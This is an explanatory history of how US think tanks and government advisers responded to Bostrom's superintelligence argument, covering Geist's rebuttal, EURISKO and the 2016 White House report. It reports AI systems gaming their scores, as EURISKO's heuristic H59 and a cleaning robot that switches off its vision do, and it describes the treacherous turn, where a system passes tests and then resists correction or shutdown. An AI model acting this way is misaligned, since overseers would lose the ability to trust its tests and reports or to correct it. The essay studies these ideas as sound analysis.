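# How US security analysts treated superintelligence and AI extinction risk before 2023

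## The extinction argument and the analysts who had to respond to it

Superintelligence is hypothetical machine intelligence that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The idea that such a machine could wipe out humanity is decades old, but it reached a wide public only in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In the same year, the US Department of Defense began to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a central part of its plans for competing with China and Russia. Think tanks that advise the US government on defence and foreign policy wrote about AI at length over the next eight years, but few of their reports dealt with extinction. Some analysts argued against the idea, some postponed the question, and a small number took it seriously.

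Bostrom's best-selling book would have been hard for security analysts to miss. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that Elon Musk and Bill Gates had recommended the book and that speaking trips had taken Bostrom to Google's headquarters and a presidential commission in Washington. It also noted that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". A security analyst looking for expert guidance in 2015 would therefore have found many prominent researchers disagreeing with famous technologists.

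### Bostrom's argument

The book does not claim that extinction is certain, or that superintelligence is near. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise map of the book, gives the central claim as follows: an explosive rise in machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of it. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

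1. Machines can exceed human ability. They already do so at chess and many other games, and human-level intelligence is not a natural ceiling.
2. The rise may be fast. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that is better at it than people are could design a still better machine, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
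3. The first system to go through such a rise could gain a lead that nobody else, human or machine, is able to close.
4. Ability and goals are independent. A very capable system need not have humane or even sensible aims.
5. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and to resist correction.
6. A badly specified goal could therefore end in human extinction, because people depend on the same resources and might try to switch the system off.

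The philosophical part of the argument rests mostly on the two claims about goals, which Bostrom (2012) had worked out two years before the book. *The Superintelligent Will* uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. According to the orthogonality thesis, this skill can serve any end, so a brilliant system could without contradiction have the sole goal of calculating the digits of pi. Such a system is probably easier to build than one that cares about human welfare.

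The companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that certain sub-goals help with almost any final goal. The paper lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. None of them requires malice or a survival instinct, which is why Bostrom objects to the word "drive". He compares them to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but most people do because trouble with the tax office would interfere with other things they want. A modest goal doesn't offer much protection either. A system with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources indefinitely to check that it had made 32.

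Bostrom adds in the same paper that a system facing rivals of similar power may lose more than it gains by expanding, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such competition would change its reasons for acting. The argument is strongest for a single system without equals, so it depends heavily on how quickly a system rises to that position.

Speed was also where critics pushed hardest. The book treats the growth of intelligence as a ratio:

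$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. At some "crossover point" the system itself supplies most of the effort. After that, every gain in ability adds to the effort, and growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a sympathetic review from 2015, collected three doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so no single improvement would raise them all and no one project could plausibly outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found surprisingly little evidence that more money for a technology leads to faster progress in it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading researchers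 on neural networks, thought that rising complexity might limit machines as it limits human minds. These doubts concern how fast and how far machines might improve. They don't address the claims about goals, though a slow rise would give people more time to notice a bad goal and correct it.

Anyone who has bought weapons for a government will also object that the system should be tested before release. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently capable system with a harmful goal would also behave well under test, since good behaviour is how it gets released, and would change course only once people could no longer stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn". The reply is coherent, but it means that no run of good test results could fully rule out the danger.

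The book is careful about dates. It combines several small surveys of experts, whose median estimates gave a 10% chance that a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom thought the experts had put too little weight on late dates, and pointed out that forecasters had been placing human-level machines about twenty years ahead since the 1940s. The chapter concludes only that the topic is "worth a closer look". Brundage complained that newspaper articles debunking the book kept missing this. They listed the failings of current AI, when the book's point was that making advanced AI safe might be hard enough to justify starting decades early.

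Starting early would mean working out how to control a superintelligence. In Betz's reconstruction, there are two ways to do this: limit what it can do, or shape what it aims at. Bostrom considers limits unreliable against something cleverer than the people who set them, which leaves shaping its aims. Researchers now use the term alignment for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers and users intend. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, gives an example of the difficulty: an AI instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

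### Narrow, general and out of control

Much of the later disagreement depends on how a few terms are used. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks. The standard example is a chess program that can beat the world champion but do nothing else. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), was before 2023 a hypothetical system that would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers on defence do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, defines them as the same thing. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes society or military power on the scale of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, whether or not it is general.

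In 2014 nearly all AI in use was narrow, and the armed forces had good reason to value it. Bostrom himself cites DART, a scheduling tool that the US military used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that DART alone had more than repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This is a demanding standard for security analysts, who usually study wars that societies survive.

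Writers use "loss of control" in different senses. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses the phrase for systems operating beyond human oversight, either because people have let oversight lapse or because the system has actively undermined it. Military writers often mean something smaller, such as a weapon that malfunctions and hits the wrong target. The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 helps distinguish the two senses. Automated trading programs sold the same contracts back and forth, and a trillion dollars of value briefly disappeared. An automatic stop then halted trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Bostrom retells the episode for its lessons about automation, but warns that the programs were not especially intelligent and that the threat they posed was fundamentally different from that of superintelligence. A report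 on accidents of this sort may be excellent without addressing the extinction argument.

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular manufacturing. Gubrud defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain, can reason with general knowledge and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person. He was concerned because human labour limits how quickly states can arm, and without that limit, rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressed to build first and perhaps to strike first. He also described an intelligence explosion and the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control. That prospect frightened him, but he was more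 frightened that the technology might arrive already committed to warfare and divided against itself. He proposed arms control and, eventually, a single international security system.

Hardly anyone picked the term up from him. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested the same words in about 2002 as a title for a book Goertzel was editing, and that someone pointed out the 1997 paper only some years later. Goertzel then spread the phrase, so it came into general use through computer science, though it had first appeared in security writing.

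### The think tanks and the Third Offset

The organisations that wrote most about military AI have different funders. RAND, the oldest, grew out of an Army Air Forces project of the 1940s. It describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, for instance in the front matter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense pay for much of its defence work under standing contracts, so military sponsors often choose the questions that RAND teams study. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) rely more on foundations, companies and governments, and their donors include arms manufacturers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University followed in 2019.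 Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported research on catastrophic risks from AI.

They write for Pentagon officials, congressional staff, military officers and journalists, and many of their authors have been officials or hope to be. Robert Work, for example, ran CNAS before becoming deputy secretary of defense in 2014. These readers want something they can put into a budget or a strategy. The Pentagon plans its spending five years at a time, and the law required its main strategy review through 2014, the Quadrennial Defense Review, to look twenty years ahead. The planning documents that Gubrud criticised in 1997 covered a similar span, with new "peer competitors" expected between 2005 and 2025.

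In the surveys reported in Bostrom's book, experts gave human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A twenty-year planning period starting in 2014 would end in 2034, between those two dates. An analyst could therefore call general AI too remote to plan for, based on the 2040 date, or a low-probability event within the planning period, based on the 2022 date.

AI came onto the think tanks' agenda by another route. In November 2014 the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an innovation programme that he expected to grow into a third "offset strategy". In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's other strengths. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia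 had precision weapons too. Robert Work, who led the effort, looked for the next lead in AI and autonomy. He named five areas: learning systems that search large amounts of data for warning signs, machines that help commanders decide, equipment that helps individual soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that can keep working under electronic and cyber attack.

Every item on that list is narrow AI. The list also presents AI as something the United States would own and direct, and the worry is that an opponent might field it first. A think-tank author who started from the Third Offset could write at length about procurement, doctrine, Chinese investment and the ethics of autonomous weapons without encountering the question of whether people would stay in control of a machine more capable than themselves.

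### Rebuttal, postponement and omission

"They dismissed it" can describe three quite different things in these texts. The quoted examples below are invented.

A rebuttal gives reasons why the risk is not real, for example that intelligence alone gives a machine no power over the physical world, so the fear of a takeover is groundless. The nuclear-security scholar Edward Geist came close to a rebuttal in 2015, when he argued that superintelligence was a distraction. Rebuttals are the easiest form of response to judge, because a reader can check whether the reasons answer the argument Bostrom actually made and whether later events supported them.

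Postponement is the argument that the risk may be real but is too distant to matter now: "General AI may one day pose grave dangers, but it is decades away and need not concern defence planners." This combines a forecast with a judgement about what to do. The forecast might be reasonable and the advice still wrong, if preparation also takes decades. Brundage made this point in reply to the book's early critics. A fair assessment has to ask what experts expected at the time and, separately, whether distance was a good reason to do nothing.

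When a report doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction risk, the omission is poor evidence of what its author believed. A long report on AI and the future of war might, for example, make no claim more ambitious than "By 2030 AI will speed up logistics, intelligence and targeting." Its author may have thought the idea of extinction absurd, never encountered it, or been answering a sponsor's question about targeting. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the report, such as the terms of the contract or the author's other writing.

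Many think-tank reports from 2018 to 2022 defined general AI and then explicitly limited their scope to narrow AI. This counts as postponement if the author's stated reason was that general AI was far off, and as omission otherwise.

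## 2015: a nuclear-security scholar argues that superintelligence is a distraction

Edward Geist's *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015) is probably the fullest rebuttal of Bostrom from the security field before 2023. It appeared on 30 July in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans. Geist, who had a doctorate in history, was then a nuclear-security fellow at Stanford University. He had already held a fellowship at RAND and, according to the Bulletin, later worked there as a policy analyst.

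Geist wrote that Bostrom was offering "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". The problem is superintelligence, and the solution is to give such a machine humane goals before it becomes too powerful to correct. Geist claimed that sixty years of AI research had already shown superintelligence to be a practical impossibility. Some AI researchers, such as Andrew Ng, instead treated it as a problem for the far future, if it arises at all. Ng compared the worry to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", a remark repeated in *Superintelligence FAQ*. Although Geist ruled out superintelligence, he saw no barrier to human-level AI, and he agreed with Bostrom that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

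### The General Problem Solver

Most of Geist's case is historical. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon and Allen Newell, a RAND researcher, were building the General Problem Solver, a program they hoped would confirm this. It used means-ends analysis, which meant comparing the current state of a problem with the goal, picking out a difference between them, and looking for a permitted step that would reduce it. If the program could not yet take that step, it set a new sub-goal of making the step possible.

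With enough computing time, the program could solve any fully specified symbolic problem, such as a logic puzzle. It handled most practical problems badly because they aren't fully specified. Simon and Newell even tried to make the program improve itself. Geist thought this was almost certainly the first attempt at a self-improving reasoning machine, but it didn't lead to an intelligence explosion. The two men had also predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, which was about thirty years too early.

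Geist took the explanation from Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford. Feigenbaum wrote in the 1970s that AI researchers had put nearly all their effort into clever methods of inference, but found that almost any method would do, because "the power resides in the knowledge". A program for diagnosing infections, for example, is useful mainly because of its knowledge of infections. Geist concluded that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining its own reasoning procedures. He did find a weak point in Bostrom's argument here, since Bostrom had speculated that a superintelligence might deduce much about the world from logic and a few elementary facts.

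Feigenbaum was right about the programs of the time, whose knowledge people typed in by hand. His lesson applies less well to machines that acquire knowledge for themselves, such as the Google DeepMind game-playing program in Geist's own essay. It started out knowing nothing about how to play its Atari games, and taught itself to play some of them in an aggressive style that no human could match. Its knowledge came from its learning method, so a better method would have produced more knowledge from the same amount of play. If power lies in knowledge, the important question is how quickly a machine can acquire it, and we can't learn that from the failure of the General Problem Solver.

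### Worst cases and typical cases

Geist thought more knowledge would not help much either, because reasoning slows down as knowledge grows. He cited Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who recounted how mathematical work in the 1980s had shown that even simple-looking languages for representing knowledge were intractable. In the worst case, the time needed to answer a query grows exponentially with the number of facts. If each extra fact doubles the work, a query over 30 facts takes about a billion steps, and one over 60 takes about a billion billion. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more facts. Geist thought neural networks faced the same trade-off. He added that they did not yet reason as well as the best older programs, which was true in 2015 but stopped being true well before 2026.

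But a worst-case result describes the hardest cases of a problem, and typical cases may be far easier. Perfect play at chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes exponential time. Machines still overtook the best human players in the 1990s, because beating a person doesn't require perfect play. The same limits apply to brains. Geist himself explained that people use fallible heuristics, or rules of thumb, for many problems because even the most powerful computer that physics allows could not solve them in a reasonable time. Machines can use heuristics too, and nothing in the mathematics limits those heuristics to the human level.

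Geist also accused Bostrom of contradicting himself. Bostrom admits that no physical computer could run a perfect Bayesian agent, one that makes the best possible use of all its evidence, yet his superintelligences seemed to Geist uncomfortably close to that ideal. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on the book, Bostrom introduced the ideal agent as a standard for judging imperfect ones. A superintelligence would have to be much better than people, which is a lower standard.

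What the premise does support is diminishing returns. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Geist was claiming that recalcitrance climbs as a system gets smarter. Suppose that a system with ability $I$ does all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to $I$, and that recalcitrance grows as $I^k$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{cI}{I^{k}} = cI^{1-k}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If $k = 0$, improvement never gets harder and ability grows exponentially. If $k = 1$, it grows in a straight line. If $k = 2$, it grows roughly as the square root of time, so each doubling takes much longer than the one before, but growth never stops. Recalcitrance that rises exponentially with ability is nearer to what Geist had in mind. Ability then grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time, and for practical purposes that is a wall.

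Nobody in 2015 knew which of these curves was right. Bengio, who had similar doubts to Geist's, called his own version a hypothesis and said, in a passage Brundage quotes, that researchers could make only informed guesses. Geist was sometimes as careful, as when he wrote that technical hurdles would "likely forestall" a sudden superintelligence, but his evidence did not support his stronger claim of "practical impossibility."

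### EURISKO's two tournaments

Geist's most interesting evidence is EURISKO, a program that won a wargame championship twice. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built it to discover new concepts and heuristics. In his 1983 account of the program, *EURISKO*, Lenat explained that he stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another. The procedure that chose what the program did next could also be changed.

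The game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. Lenat, who had never played it, entered by hand 146 concepts from the rules, such as armour and agility, and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the designs, fought simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, put the total at some 10,000 battles. Each morning Lenat went through the night's results and threw out the design rules he thought were bad.

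At the 1981 tournament, most players brought about twenty lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It lost more ships than its opponent in each exchange of fire, but it had many more to begin with. In a typical battle, 81 of its ships faced 15 after one exchange, 70 faced 11 after two, and 46 faced one after four. Some of its ideas simply exploited the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

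The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast, unarmoured ships. Johnson reported that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if it won a third time, and Lenat withdrew. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the wins and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

These victories seem to count against Geist's point about intractability. Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship with roughly ten possible values each, which makes around $10^{50}$ possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 of them. No computer could check every possible fleet. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model of it that the best fleet was about twenty huge ships. EURISKO found a better one in about 1,300 hours of computing time, with Lenat's help.

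One wargame is limited evidence for either side, though. An entry by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls EURISKO one of the first recursively self-improving systems. But Lenat's later work based on it seems to have yielded little else of practical use, according to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*. Outsiders also had no source code to check for decades, until White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, described finding it in a Stanford archive in November 2023.

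Geist also criticized a scenario that Bostrom had borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, persuades someone to mix proteins ordered by mail, and uses the result to build, in stages, microscopic factories that kill everyone. Geist objected that invention takes countless failures, and that even smarter-than-human machines would have to go through them.

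Lenat agreed that discovery requires experiments, but he allowed simulated ones, and EURISKO's battles were all simulated before the tournament. He also pointed out that a program experimenting inside a simulation of Newton's physics might arrive at Newton's laws but never Einstein's. Geist's premise is therefore fairly strong for chemistry and biology, where somebody usually has to run a physical experiment, but weaker for work that a computer can test by itself. Improving AI software, the step on which an intelligence explosion depends, is largely work of that kind. Its experiments still use computing time, so Geist had identified a real constraint on how fast AI could improve.

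### Goals that drift

Bostrom's remedy was to give a machine good goals while it was still weak and then rely on its own interest in preserving them. Geist thought that reasoning would itself change the goals. A program gets better at hard problems largely by inventing higher-level concepts and restating the problem in terms of them, which lets it ignore most of the detail. But the machine has no guaranteed way to check that a goal restated like this still means the same thing, because logic is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine in every case whether two statements are equivalent. A machine with the goal of protecting people might, for instance, develop a more useful concept of "person" that leaves some people out.

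His example was again EURISKO, which needed supervision to prevent what he called pathological changes to its control structure. Lenat's paper confirms the facts. Lenat had hoped that the program would usefully rewrite its own control code, but the attempts "always resulted in bugs". One new heuristic, H59, rose almost to the maximum score for usefulness. Lenat found that it did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could edit any part of the code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to edit. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. Luckily, EURISKO deleted that rule early in the process.

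H59 scored well on the program's measure of success without being useful, but the measure itself stayed the same, so this is not quite an example of a drifting goal. The aim of winning the tournaments didn't change either, and EURISKO achieved it through loopholes that, as Lenat admitted, had little to do with real naval design. The case illustrates Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals at least as well as Geist's worry about unstable ones.

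The argument from undecidability also relies on the worst case. No procedure can check every possible change of concepts, but a cautious machine could limit itself to changes it could check, though it would probably improve more slowly. EURISKO's protected code involved a similar trade-off, since it kept the scoring reliable by restricting what the program could modify. So Geist may well have been right that it would be hard for a machine to improve itself quickly while keeping its goals fixed.

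If Geist was right, Bostrom's remedy faces a serious problem, but the danger remains. Geist expected goals to mutate "likely into some sort of analogue of the biological imperatives to survive and reproduce". He expected this even of near-human systems, which he thought far more plausible than Bostrom's superintelligences. Bostrom's convergent sub-goals include staying in operation and acquiring resources, which reproduction requires. Geist had therefore granted that human-level AI was possible, that its goals would probably drift towards self-preservation, and that designers could not reliably prevent this. The essay doesn't pursue this loss-of-control problem, which makes advanced AI harder to manage than it is in Bostrom's account.

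A serious answer to Bostrom could have been that people already live among human-level agents with selfish goals and restrain them with police, courts and armies. It could have added that machines whose goals drifted might end up with different goals from one another, and so find it hard to act together against anyone. But it would also have had to explain how the usual restraints work on something that can copy itself.

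### What superintelligence was supposed to distract from

Geist called the risks of self-improving machines "grossly exaggerated". He wrote that the resources going into Bostrom's kind of safety research would be better spent on existential risks that people already faced. He was thinking of nuclear weapons and how ordinary AI could make them more dangerous. DARPA, for example, was developing drones to hunt submarines. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are very hard to find, so a country that has them can expect to retaliate after a surprise attack. If drones could track them, the country would be less sure of this, and a government in a crisis might feel pressure to fire first. Technology little better than a self-driving car's could be enough to create this danger. Geist returned to AI and nuclear war in his later work at RAND.

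The warning about submarines is a good one whether or not superintelligence is possible. Calling superintelligence a distraction from it also assumes that both subjects compete for the same limited money and attention. Geist gave no evidence that they compete for money. He mentioned Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of that was to go towards a centre led by Bostrom. The gift was private money from a man who had publicly recommended Bostrom's book. Geist named no nuclear programme that was short of money because of it, and gave no reason to think that Musk would otherwise have funded one.

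Attention is a more plausible case, since an official who spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on submarines. But interest in one danger can also increase interest in another. Transcend Media Service's repost includes a photograph with a caption about an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 AI experts had signed the letter, as had Stephen Hawking, whom Geist quotes as fearing that AI could end the human race. Hawking's signature is evidence that at least one person worried about both dangers.

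Some later versions of the argument assume a fixed budget more explicitly. The 2025 Brookings article *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes policymakers' shift of attention away from existential risk "in the face of increasingly limited resources". It also calls safety measures necessary as AI approaches human-level intelligence, a qualification Geist did not make.

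Geist's advice also depends on how unlikely superintelligence is, and he was inconsistent about this. He called it a practical impossibility in one place, but wrote in another that the problem "probably" did not exist. Only the first claim would be reason enough to dismiss a risk of human extinction, and only if his evidence could support it. Nuclear war is also unlikely in any given year, yet scholars like Geist devote careers to it because of how bad it would be. Deciding how much priority to give superintelligence would take at least a rough probability and some idea of what early research could achieve.

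### Two defences of Bostrom

Brundage's review came out nine days after Geist's essay, but the journal had accepted it on 18 July, so it was not a reply. Brundage worked on science policy at Arizona State University, outside the security think tanks. He argued that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis", the view that people could go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence. He was less sure about the intelligence explosion and thought the book "hardly settles the issue", but he defended doing research in the meantime.

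Brundage thought Bostrom's book is useful for designing less powerful systems that behave ethically, even if no dominant superintelligence ever arises. If so, some of the same research would serve both Bostrom's purpose and Geist's, since Geist wanted policymakers to attend to the AI that was already on its way. EURISKO's H59 suggests this is plausible, because even a weak program from the early 1980s gamed its own score. But Brundage didn't say how large the overlap was, and this research wouldn't address the danger from drones that find submarines exactly as their designers intend.

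He also found that the book had few practical proposals. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but says little about which technologies he means or how to do this. He stresses cooperation between AI projects without explaining how to get competing companies to cooperate. A Pentagon official in 2015 would have found a specific military programme to worry about in Geist's work, but hardly anything comparable in Bostrom's.

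Two years later, the Bulletin published a defence of the extinction argument, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017). It responded to Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, rather than to Geist. Shermer had argued that people who fear AI project human traits such as vengefulness onto computers, and that no programmer would bother to include those traits. He also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that a machine without feelings could not want anything.

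Torres replied that the argument requires neither malice nor emotion. People who build a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants. They do it because their goals differ from the ants' and they are far more powerful. A heat-seeking missile has no feelings about its target either. This is a sound answer to Shermer, and it agrees with what Bostrom had written about goals, but it barely addresses Geist's case, because Geist never supposed that the machine had to be evil.

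The two Bulletin articles do conflict over speed. Shermer expected incremental progress that would leave time to see a superintelligence coming. Torres answered that AI systems, unlike cars and other technologies, can build better versions of themselves, and that this feedback loop can produce exponential growth. To support this, Torres claimed that software could already design software better than people can, which was an overstatement in 2017. Whether the loop produces an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Geist had given reasons to expect them to become much harder to find, which Torres did not discuss. Torres wrote that "no one really knows" how probable an intelligence explosion was.

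## 2016 and early 2017: government advisers put the question off

A little over a year after Geist's essay, the White House gave its view of superintelligence in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Three months later JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the Pentagon, gave its view in a study of military AI. Neither group claimed that superintelligence was impossible, but security analysts who wanted to leave general AI out of a report could now cite the White House or JASON instead of arguing the point themselves.

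The council coordinates science policy across the federal government. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency had seats on the subcommittee that prepared the report. White House staff also held five public workshops and collected 161 written comments.

### "At least decades"

The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and general AI, and noted that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little progress. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would achieve general AI "for at least decades". In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and his chief technology officer Megan Smith said they thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years.

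The council then described an intelligence explosion, which could at worst cause human extinction. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", although it thought "some attention" to them was prudent. This postponed the question, since the council did not argue that the danger was unreal. In a footnote, it called explosive growth far from certain and suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually "even after surpassing human intelligence". In that case, people would still end up sharing the world with more capable machines, but later.

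The council's own evidence was less reassuring than the covering letter. Its footnote on the expert consensus put the range of expert opinion at "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away. Sixteen pages later it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Holdren and Smith's 20 years ran out in 2036. Bostrom had used the same survey data in his book, where the experts also gave a 10% chance by 2022. A straight line between the two estimates gives, for 2036,

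$$10\% + 40\% \times \frac{14}{18} \approx 41\%$$

A straight line is a crude estimate, and the survey's definition of human-level AI differed slightly from the council's. Still, only a very odd curve through those two points would make human-level AI by 2036 "very unlikely".

The council did have reasons to distrust the survey. It cited a review of 95 predictions made since 1950, most of which had placed general AI within the next 20 years, which is a fair reason to suspect that experts expect it too soon. It also cited a finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding supports more uncertainty in both directions, so it also weakens the covering letter's forecast. A decade later, security officials were far more confident of the early date. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed current and former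 US decision-makers in 2026. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that the median respondent was 90% confident that AGI would arrive by 2040.

### Watching for milestones

If the date is uncertain, one sensible response is to look for warning signs. Researchers at the White House workshops suggested three kinds:

- A single system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks. A robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person would be an example.
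- One method takes over work that used to need several different methods.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

The council recommended that its subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials. It also recommended that the government watch for them in other countries and that companies help keep the government informed.

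Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted the interview in its post *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, but he saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks for general AI. If it was three or five decades away, he said, the children or grandchildren of people alive in 2016 would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

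Monitoring for milestones works only if the warning comes early enough. If learning to control a general AI takes 20 years and the clearest milestone arrives five years before the AI does, people will see it coming but won't have enough time to prepare. The council did not estimate either period. It recommended that the results of monitoring be reported to senior officials but did not say what those officials should do next.

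The milestones were also so vague that they could be reached without anyone noticing. JASON's study, published only three months later, treated a limited form of transfer learning as an ordinary engineering technique. JASON explained that the Pentagon could take a network that someone else had trained on everyday photographs and retrain only its last few layers to recognise military images. This was much more modest than the Russian poetry example, but it used the same idea, and nobody could have said exactly when the milestone was reached. The council itself foresaw that competition might also make companies more secretive about their progress.

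### The same policies either way

The council also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while funding some research on longer-term ones.

Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning the sure-thing principle. If the same option is best whether or not an event happens, you can choose it without knowing how likely the event is. The principle is sound, but the council simply asserted that one set of policies was best in both cases.

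The claim is fairly convincing for technical research. The council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote with colleagues. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess and therefore switches off its own vision. Engineers would want to prevent this in any robot. In its comments to the White House, Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics for dealing with long-term risks. Two of them, reward hacking and the supervision of systems that people cannot constantly check, were also in Amodei's paper.

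Even MIRI, which worried about superintelligence more than almost anyone, advised against broad regulation at that stage and called the council's policy recommendations on general AI "reasonable". In 2016 the people most afraid of superintelligence were mainly asking Washington for research money, which is the best evidence in the council's favour.

Outside technical research, though, some policies would differ depending on whether the fears are justified, most importantly those affecting how quickly AI advances. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council saw a strong case for spending more. It quoted Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Someone who thinks the fears are groundless should agree with Furman. But if they are justified, spending that speeds up AI in general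 also leaves less time to learn how to control it. A worried government would put new money into safety first, and might want to slow other AI research.

The council also wanted agencies to release large numbers of datasets to accelerate AI research, and it noted with approval that the code from a DARPA contest for programs that find and repair security flaws was now public. Such openness is a good way to spread useful technology, but not a system that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, because nobody can take the code back.

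Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, proposed rules that only a government worried about AI would be likely to adopt, since inspecting the world's computer laboratories would be expensive and intrusive. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, even where companies claimed trade secrecy. He admitted that this disclosure might help people build harmful systems. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The council asked companies to keep officials informed but proposed no inspections.

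For the longer term, MIRI proposed that governments encourage developers in different companies and countries to work together to avoid a race. This would have been awkward for the Pentagon, which was committed to the Third Offset.

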